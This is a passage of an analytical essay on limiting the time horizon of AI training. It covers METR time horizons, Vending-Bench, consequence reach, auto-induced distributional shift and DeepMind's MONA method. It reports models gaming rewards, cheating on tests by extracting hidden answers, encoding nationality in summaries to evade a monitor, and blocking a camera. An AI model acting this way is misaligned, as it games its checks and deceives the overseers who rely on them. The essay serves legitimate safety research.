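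How much an agent can do in six hours depends on the equipment. In one *KLong* run, the agent issued commands quickly while it read the paper and wrote code, then slowed down as it waited for experiments. Faster chips would have let it run more experiments in the same six hours. Models also get faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated times of about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A 75-minute limit would give Sol time for one task and Astra time for almost two. Parallel agents can do much more within the same limit, since 300 subagents working for an hour do 300 hours of work between them.

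Waiting has the opposite effect. The agent that renamed its account in the simulated software company spent most of its turns waiting for a reply. An agent that starts a four-hour experiment uses two-thirds of a six-hour limit without making a decision. The limit also depends on how the software schedules the work. With a fixed timeout, most *KLong* runs ended together and queued for the judge while other machines sat idle, so the researchers used partial rollouts to keep those machines busy. If the clock stops while a run is paused, six hours of running time can be spread over several days.

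Whether waiting should count toward the horizon depends on what happens during the wait. If an agent places a real advertisement and waits six hours for sales, the advertisement is still having effects, so those hours belong in the horizon. If it waits for a program to finish on an isolated computer, the delay depends mostly on the hardware. Elapsed time is therefore a better measure for agents working with real customers and markets than for agents in a sandbox, where developers can also make time run much faster than real time.

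### Simulated time

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and another tool skips to the next day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the business's net worth at the end.

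Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. If that run took 5 to 10 hours, simulated time passed 530 to 1,070 times as fast as real time. At that speed, the three weeks before the shop agent's payoff would take 28 to 57 minutes of real time. A one-day cap on running time would therefore still allow training to reward plans that pay off months later in the simulation.

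Vending-Bench is a test, but developers could train on a similar simulation. Backlund and Petersson point out that it measures the ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require, and that developers who optimize for such tests might strengthen that ability. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but every model tested failed in some runs. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

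That run covered about 18 days in 1,076 messages, or roughly 60 a day, while the 222-day run averaged at most nine a day. So the limit on messages didn't determine the length of the simulated period. Newer tests often set that length directly. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, notes that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and that tests of this type charge the business whether or not the agent acts. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports that another test, Gaia2, has a wait tool that lets hours of simulated time pass in minutes.

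Supporters of a cap are concerned about agents that give something up now for a later gain. Simulated time captures this because the agent spends money on one date and earns it back on a later one. It also shows which orders a hard cutoff penalizes. The Vending-Bench score includes cash and stock on hand but apparently not goods in transit, so an order that arrives after the run ends lowers the score, however well the goods would have sold.

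But the unit is only a label in the software. If a developer renamed each day an hour, the 222-day run would last just over nine days, with the same orders, sales and rewards. The new label might still affect what the model learns, since it would be part of the model's input and language models are trained on a lot of text about what people do in an hour or a week. It is unclear whether training in the simulation teaches a model to wait three weeks for a payoff or to wait a certain number of messages. A longer wait there means more messages, but in a real shop three weeks could pass with many messages or few.

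### The time a skilled person would need

The best-known time measure in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. If *t* is the human time and *H* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

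log-odds of success = β(log₂H − log₂t)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H*, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. If β were 0.7, the model would succeed on 33% of tasks twice as long as *H* and 20% of tasks four times as long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the figures for how long the new set of tasks takes people are estimates.

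The exact figures are less certain than the trend. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. How cheating is scored can affect the figures even more. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these three estimates reliable.

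*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Results also differ between METR's tasks and everyday work. Faisal cites an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate how long a real-world task can be for models to still succeed 80% of the time. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high.

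Even a perfect measurement of the 50% horizon would describe what the finished model can do, not what training rewarded. METR says that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI works on it, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model could reach a one-week horizon by training on many problems that each take an hour, or partly by imitating recordings, as *KLong* did. A limit on the 50% horizon would therefore limit capability, and a developer could exceed it without rewarding any consequence more than an hour away.

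A cap could instead apply to the training tasks, for example by excluding any that would take a skilled person more than eight hours. One advantage over running time is that faster chips, more subagents or a better model wouldn't change a task's measured length. Another is that METR's definition excludes work that splits easily into separate parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, which resembles the chains of dependent steps that Huang and colleagues measure.

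A limit on how long tasks take people would be expensive to apply to thousands of training tasks, and the times for the longest ones would probably be guesses. Raising the limit tenfold would also have a different effect depending on where it started. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a cap from 3 minutes to 30 would change much less than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The limit would also ignore any power-seeking detour the agent adds to a task. It would not reflect how long an action's rewarded effects last, either. Signing the lease might take a person an hour, even though the training rewards its effects over two years.

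### The delay before feedback

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a feedback-based measure in a 2020 report that used biological anchors to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the amount of experience needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds, each being the amount of data a person would take about a second to process. It is unrelated to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

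Cotra needed this quantity to estimate the cost of training:

training computation = computation per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of samples

In next-word prediction, a model gets feedback on every word, so the effective horizon can be about a second. If the model had to act for a subjective day before anyone could tell whether a change to it had helped, each sample would take 86,400 times as much compute. Cotra considered short horizons of up to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), medium ones of up to a million (about 12 days), and long ones of up to a billion (about 32 years).

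Cotra's definition combines delay with noise. Suppose a change raises a model's chance of winning a game from 50% to 52%, and each game lasts an hour. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 2,500 games, or 2,500 hours of experience. But no action is more than an hour from its reward, and 2,500 copies of the model could play all the games in an hour. Making the reward noisier would lengthen Cotra's horizon without rewarding the model for planning further ahead.

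The measure can also fall while the incentive to plan ahead stays the same. An accurate value function can show within minutes whether a change improved the model's prospects for next month. That shortens the effective horizon, even though training still credits actions for next month's results. Cotra's measure therefore works better for estimating how much compute long-range training would need than for limiting such training.

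The plain delay between an action and its feedback is closer to what a cap should measure, and long delays cause developers practical problems. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) summarizes a talk by General Reasoning, a London company that works on long tasks. In the company's experience, a model can learn from data produced up to eight updates earlier. If the developer updated the model once an hour, feedback that took a week would arrive 168 updates late, a problem General Reasoning addresses with bootstrapping.

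Measuring the horizon by the time until the grade arrives can still mislead, because slow grading makes the horizon look long and fast simulation makes it look short. If a mathematician takes three weeks to check a proof, the grade depends only on the proof, not on anything else the model could influence during those weeks. If a simulator reports next year's profit within seconds, training still rewards the model for choices that raise profit a year later in the simulation.

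### How long training runs last today

There is little public evidence about how long leading companies let a single rollout last. *KLong*'s six-hour timeout is one of the few published figures, and it comes from a team at five universities. Companies more often publish limits in tokens. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, generating the 128,000 tokens that Microsoft AI allows would take about 43 minutes, and using CompactionRL's budget of up to 320,000 tokens would take less than two hours, plus the time spent waiting for tools. A million-token trace like the ones DeepSeek's software can handle would take about five and a half hours.

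Published test times are on a similar scale. Besides the 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, *The Agent Board* lists an average of 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens per run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a set of 46 command-line tasks. These times are weak evidence about training, because a developer can train a model on episodes that are shorter or longer than public test runs.

Evidence for rollouts of days or weeks is even weaker. ZenML describes General Reasoning's plans for episodes that long but gives no measured durations, and Rohin Shah's "a week or a month at most" was a forecast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, which is a practical reason to expect most rollouts to be shorter. That reason is weaker for simulations,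 which can run through a year of business in an afternoon.

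## How far do the consequences that training rewards reach?

Consequence reach is the longest delay between an action and an event it causes that changes the training update making that action more or less likely. It excludes any part of the wait for a grade when the model's actions can no longer affect the result, such as the three weeks a mathematician spends checking a proof. An action can change the rewards for later actions without getting credit, but this doesn't count towards its reach because training doesn't reinforce the action for that effect.

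We can find how far the rewarded consequences reach by tracing the chain from an action to a change in the world, then to a measurement, a reward and a training update.

### Tracing one email

Suppose an agent has to persuade a café owner to book a product demonstration. On a Monday morning, it makes five tool calls to look up the owner's address, read the earlier correspondence, check the calendar, save a draft and send the email. A week later, a script checks the mailbox and gives a reward of 1 if the owner has accepted.

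| Link | What happens | Time since the first call |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent makes five tool calls | 0 to 3 minutes |
| Change in the world | The owner accepts by email | 5 days |
| Measurement | The script checks the mailbox | 7 days |
| Reward | The script records a 1 | 7 days |
| Update | The algorithm makes all five calls more likely | 9 days |

The consequence reach is seven days, because the agent gains from anything that produces a reply before the check. The reply came on day five, but one on day six would have counted too. The two days between the reward and the update don't extend the reach unless the agent can still change the recorded score, for example through a program it left running. The same run lasted five environment steps and three minutes.

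The trace also shows which behavior training rewards. An agent that offers a steep discount gets its reward if the owner accepts within the week, even if the company loses money on the deal a month later. If the script instead checked the account's profit after 60 days, the five calls would be the same, but the discount would lower the reward. If a judge model rated the email as soon as the agent sent it, the reach would be a few seconds, although the judge might base its rating on a prediction of the reply.

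Under discounting, even very distant rewards change the update slightly, so the definition needs a minimum weight below which an event doesn't count.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Most developers would probably call the three minutes of tool calls an episode. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward, such as a chess game or a conversation with a user. But *Scheming AIs* normally uses "episode" to mean the incentivized episode, the period over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. In the email example, the incentivized episode lasts seven days.

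Carlsmith gives an upper bound on the length of the incentivized episode. If training began on January 1, 2023, and ended on July 1, the episode could not be longer than six months, because no update could have depended on anything that happened later. It might be much shorter. The bound applies only to real-world events, not to simulated time.

Carlsmith admits that the incentivized episode is "harder to directly measure and define" than the intuitive one, and warns readers not to assume they know how long it is. He suggests studying the details of the training process and running experiments instead.

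Sometimes the two kinds of episode differ by design. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on games such as Minesweeper, Hangman and Wordle. The model played each game three times. The game reset after each attempt, but the record of earlier attempts stayed in the model's context. The algorithm applied a single reward, the number of successful attempts, to all three.

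Lin and colleagues call each attempt at Wordle an episode, and each lasted at most ten steps. A cap of ten steps per episode would have permitted their whole experiment, even though a guess in the first attempt could earn credit for a win in the third, up to 30 steps later. They wanted credit to carry across attempts because it teaches a model to give up early reward in exchange for information. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5.2 on two games it had not trained on.

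A commenter on Carlsmith's text on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls the incentivized episode a confused concept. The commenter objects that no definition can guarantee that training won't push a model to care about later events. A developer with excellent tools for reading a model's internal states could reward signs that the model cared about next year. The rewards would arrive immediately, yet training would be pushing the model towards a long-term goal. The commenter prefers the term "incentivizing episode", because developers can know which events produce the incentive but not everything the incentive favors.

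The commenter is right about goals. Carlsmith agrees that short-term rewards can favor a long-term goal, but still counts such a goal as extending beyond the episode. The objection is weaker against consequence reach, which describes only the events that feed into an update. A cap on reach can therefore ensure that training won't credit an action with anything that happens after a certain point, but the model may still care about what happens then.

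The commenter also says that the only safe boundary is the end of training. That seems too strong, because for some algorithms we can work out exactly which later events affect the credit for an action.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's future self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. These are the rewards:

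| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0 so that only the current reward should count. A learner passed the test if it mostly defected and failed if it mostly cooperated.

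Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. In this game, the incentive to cooperate is always present, and setting γ to 0 is supposed to keep it hidden. A horizon cap is likewise meant to hide long-range incentives that remain present.

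### Why plain REINFORCE defected

Plain REINFORCE passed the test. The arithmetic shows why. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, the expected update to *p* is proportional to

(reward for cooperating now) − (reward for defecting now)

This is −1 − (−½) = −½ after a defection and 0 − ½ = −½ after cooperation, so the expected update always favors defecting. The agent gets the extra 1 for having cooperated last time whichever move it makes now, so the 1 cancels out.

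Carlsmith considered a similar example, in which each day's agent could take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and was unsure whether an unexpectedly good day would reinforce the habits that led to it. With plain REINFORCE, it doesn't on average, because a good day strengthens whichever move the agent happens to make that day, and those effects cancel across the two moves.

### Why some Q-learners cooperated

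Q-learning failed the test in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, and the behavior persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

This version of Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that each action has brought so far. It usually picks the action with the higher average, and one time in ten it picks at random. The trouble is that the averages mix different periods of behavior. Suppose the agent spends half its time in a period when it cooperates on 95% of moves, and half in a period when it defects on 95%. The average rewards would be roughly:

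| Period | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both together | −0.10 | −0.41 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating in either period. But most cooperative moves come from the period with high rewards and most defections from the period with low ones, so cooperating looks better overall. The agent gets credit for its earlier cooperation because it tends to repeat its moves.

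In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07. For that to happen, about 7% of cooperative moves must have followed a defection, and about 57% of defections must have followed another defection. Those shares imply cooperation 86% of the time, which fits the reported range.

The failure depended on how the researchers started the agent. They gave it one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −½, and began every run as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect.

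Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, though later theory is relevant. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Bell and co-authors about environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy. In such environments, learners that rely on value estimates can't settle on a policy if another action looks better while they follow it, and they may miss the best policy. Constant cooperation appears to be such a policy, since defecting looks better to an agent that nearly always cooperates. That would fit with agents that kept returning to cooperation without fully settling on it. But the Q-learning result comes from one toy problem with a special starting point, so it is better evidence that such failures can happen than that they are common.

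### What selection between agents changed

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Each agent still learned by REINFORCE with γ = 0, but many now cooperated. Cooperation was more common with larger populations (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 agents) and shorter intervals between overwrites.

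One explanation is that selection works over a longer period than each agent's own learning does. To test this, the researchers replaced selection with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step. Each reward depends partly on the agent's previous move, and an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so selecting for high rewards tends to favor cooperators. In a population of cooperators, an agent that switches to defecting gets ½ once, which may be enough for the software to copy it. If it keeps defecting, it gets −½ on every later step, while the cooperators get 0.

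The researchers' remedy was context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents and selection after every step. With swapping, none of the Q-learners mostly cooperated any more.

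Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a news recommender learned to predict which articles people would click on. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and how much they liked the articles they saw affected how likely they were to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by changing readers' interests or by driving away unpredictable readers.

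With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, so less accurate recommenders may have been too weak to exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes and mostly slowed learning when population-based training was not used. The researchers suggest that the copies grew different from one another, so what worked for one set of readers no longer worked for another. Real users also differ from one another, so swapping may work poorly in live products.

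### What persists between a language model's episodes

Most of the language-model training described so far resembles plain REINFORCE more than Q-learning, and by default it gives an action no credit for rewards in later runs. Training can reward an action's consequences in a later run only if something the model changed lasts into that run and affects the reward there, and the algorithm credits the earlier action for that reward.

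A reset that clears only the conversation leaves many of an agent's effects in place. The agent might have left a helpful file on a server that the next run also uses, or written itself a note in a memory folder. Its bank balance and a customer's opinion of it might also carry over.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a test where most of these things persist. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Each day starts a new conversation, in which the model can make up to 60 tool calls. Its notes, stock, cash and customers' habits carry over. For example, if it repeatedly delivers 10% less than a customer ordered, that customer's orders fall by two-thirds after three weeks. The software grades the business once, at the end.

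If a developer trained a model on that grade and applied the grade to every morning, the rewarded consequences would reach almost 90 simulated days ahead, even though no conversation covered more than one day. The grade also deducts an estimate of the orders that the business will lose in the 28 days after the simulation ends.

Current models often fail to act on effects this slow. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall, and in only 12 of those it also arranged to protect all six business customers from further shortfalls within three days. The incentive was present in every run. Because a model can miss a real incentive, its behavior is a poor guide to how far its training rewards reach.

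Even when a developer gives each run its own reward, comparing runs to a group average can make one run's score depend on what happens in another. Suppose the agents in eight runs of the café task all email the same owner, and the algorithm scores each run by how far its reward is above the group average. One agent asks the owner to ignore any other emails from the company. If another run loses a reward of 1 as a result, the average falls by ⅛, so the first run's score rises by ⅛. Training would then reward an agent for sabotaging the other runs. A developer can prevent this by giving each run a separate copy of the environment, but that isn't possible with a real café owner.

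Mixing data from several versions of a model could cause the same problem the Q-learners had. Suppose one version tends to leave useful files behind and another doesn't. The first version's runs start with better files and score higher. If the developer compares all the runs with a single average and doesn't correct for which version produced them, the update will strengthen whatever the first version tends to do, including leaving the files.

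### Training on live users

Cursor also trains Composer on the responses of people using its product. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how this works:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of the model.
2. It turns users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model.
4. It tests the new version for signs that performance has got worse.
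5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. If each cycle uses only responses to the current version of the model, an edit can't get credit for anything that happens more than about five hours later. Most interactions are short enough that the model gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the usual reach is probably closer to an hour.

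Composer gamed its rewards even though their reach was short. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it faced no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it handled the data and the reward.

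Users and their code remain after each cycle ends. Bad code might cause a fault next month, and a frustrated user might stop using the product. A coding model would also score better if users with difficult requests left, just as the news recommender could become more accurate by losing unpredictable readers. If an update credited each edit only with the responses to that edit, it would not reward the model for driving those users away.

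Developers add to the pressure from the update when they choose which versions to keep. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer on live users and found that edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If a comparison like this lasted two weeks and each person used the same version throughout, a version that drove away its most demanding users in the first week could look better in the second. Jackson and colleagues don't report this problem. Randomly reassigning users to versions every day would weaken the effect in much the same way as context swapping.

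Carlsmith thinks this kind of outer selection is generally much weaker than the updates. That is plausible when a company chooses among a handful of versions, since each choice carries little information compared with billions of tokens of feedback. The selection pressure would grow if a company automated the choice and compared thousands of versions.

Cursor expects its agents to work in the background for longer and to return to the user every few hours or less often. It is adapting its training to use less frequent feedback on a complete result. As the agents work for longer, training would then reward consequences further in the future, even if no one decided to train for longer-range behavior.

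### Reading the reach from a training setup

Consequence reach matches the incentive most closely because it measures *h*, the window in the original argument for a cap. Tokens, steps and running time can vary without changing consequence reach. The email agent could reason for ten times as long or combine its five calls into one script and still gain from a reply on day six.

It is also the hardest of the four measures to read from a training configuration. A configuration file typically lists the token limit, the maximum number of turns, the timeout and γ. In the email example, the seven days would be in the scoring script, and whether the mailbox carries over to the next run would depend on the software that resets the environment. The effect of choosing between versions might be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting. A developer could also accidentally extend the reach by forgetting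 to clear a memory folder.

A developer could get some of the missing information by adding an action that slightly lowers the reward in the current run and raises it in the next, as Krueger and colleagues did, and checking whether training makes the action more common. If it does, training is crediting actions for reward in later runs. If it doesn't, training may not assign credit across runs, or the model may not have discovered the benefit. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests extremely simple for this reason, but simple tests could miss a way for credit to pass between runs that exists only in the full product.

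An upper bound is easier to find. In the real world, an observed event can't affect an update that has already happened, so the reach can't be longer than the time between an action and the last update that credits it. Measured from logs, that time would be nine days for the email agent and about five hours for Composer. The bound can be higher than the true reach, which was seven days for the email agent. It would be too low for a simulated business and for any training in which developers select versions by their results over several weeks.

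## Can a short episode reward planning for the distant future?

A short episode can reward long-range planning if whoever assigns the reward considers effects that come after the episode ends. Suppose the shop agent gives up 10 in sales to gain control of the supplier's account, and its developer counts only one day of results. A judge reads the log that evening, expects the account to bring in 200 three weeks later, and adds 200 to the reward. The move scores +190, the same as it would with a one-month window. Training has rewarded a three-week plan even though the consequence reach is less than a day.

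Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed doing this on purpose, as a safety measure.

### How MONA divides the work

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the method that Shah and colleagues favor. In the table, rᵢ is the reward for the action at step *i*, and Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much that action improves the agent's future prospects.

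| Training method | What the action at step *i* should maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … to the end of the run |
| Myopic training | rᵢ |
| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

The overseer can be a person, a handwritten rule or another model. It can ask the agent to explain itself and spend far longer judging the action than the agent spent choosing it. But it must not base its approval on what happened afterwards.

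In a blog post on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the usual source of an agent's long-range behavior "foresight-via-optimization". It works even if nobody understands why an action succeeded. MONA instead relies on "foresight-via-reward", where the overseer rewards an action for its future effects only if they can see why it would help.

Suppose the coding agent that writes tests and then code to pass them earns 0.9 for either thorough or easy tests, because the overseer can't judge how much the tests cover. The code then earns 0.5 against thorough tests and 1.0 against easy ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 either way, so training doesn't strengthen the habit of writing easy tests, even if the agent knows they would help it when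 it writes the code.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control anything its action can affect that can in turn affect a reward credited to that action. Under ordinary training, the agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the immediate state and the reward and approval for the current step. The agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about its current action.

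### Three experiments

The first two experiments each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The two training methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward counted toward the first step.

In the coding experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, ignoring coverage. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, less a small penalty for length. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and the researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced higher scores on the model's own tests than MONA did, but worse programs, as measured by separate tests that the model never saw. The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems,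 so to leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

The loan experiment was about hiding information. The model read a loan application, summarized it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

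With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, made nearly perfect decisions, and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances kindly and raised doubts about the English applicant's. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications without changing the correct answers, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

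The team later found that the monitor had little to do with the hiding. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, describes a run in which they accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the model earned a bonus for mentioning nationality. The model still used hints, probably because earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality. This weakens the experiment as a demonstration of models evading monitors, but not as a test of MONA, because the hints earned reward only at the second step.

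The third experiment allowed longer runs, of up to 50 steps. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid could push two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 for each box that went in and lost 0.01 for each step that didn't put a box in. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. They based the approval on a calculation of how well each action would serve an agent that pushed in only one box.

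With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it blocked the camera more often. Without the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Getting a box into the corner takes several moves, so an agent with a one-step horizon depended on the approval for planning.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version trained with PPO. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The contrast is slightly less reliable than these figures suggest, because in one of the three ordinary PPO training runs the agent never learned to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence from a test in which they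 started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned the trick. MONA can therefore remove a learned trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### What MONA gives up

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition, since the method doesn't maximize the total. This helped in the coding experiment, where the measurement was faulty, but it is a real loss when the measurement is sound. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how good it looked would have marked it down, and the program would probably never have learned to play it.

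Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first. They intend MONA for systems so capable that people can no longer tell good strategies from bad ones. Supporters of a horizon cap can use this point, because a developer who adopted MONA early would face its drawbacks before getting much of the benefit.

### Choosing the size of a step

The designers decide how much activity makes up one step. If they had treated the summary and the loan decision as a single step, one reward would have covered both, and the MONA model would have had the same incentive to hide nationality as the ordinary one.

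MONA does not prevent tricks that fit inside a single step. In the coding experiment, for example, some programs listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within one. They admit that this could be a severe limit for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows where the limit would fall. Longer steps are more convenient, though. When a reader asked how MONA would work for an agent that operates a computer, a reply under the blog post suggested bundling perhaps 100 clicks into each step.

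Designers can also keep the step small, let the algorithm count rewards over the next *M* steps, and use approval to cover everything after that. Raising *M* usually makes an agent more capable and more prone to tricks that take many steps, but not always. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

### Where the foresight comes from

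The MONA objective, rᵢ + Aᵢ, has the same form as the bootstrapped return r + γV(s′). Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval Aᵢ equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that is optimal over the full run. One-step training can then produce any behavior that full-length training would, including tricks that raise the measured reward.

What makes MONA safer is the source of the estimate. A value function learns from rewards that the agent's own actions produced, so it picks up tricks that nobody understands. The paper lists six ways to construct the approval, from safest to least safe:

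1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
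6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer computes the approval from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The main experiments used the second method. In the loan task, the researchers also tried something close to the fourth. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval. The model again learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would use nationality without being told it.

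The team seems to have changed its mind about prediction markets. Their blog post listed them as an acceptable source of approval, but the follow-up post rules them out, along with any other highly accurate simulator. Traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

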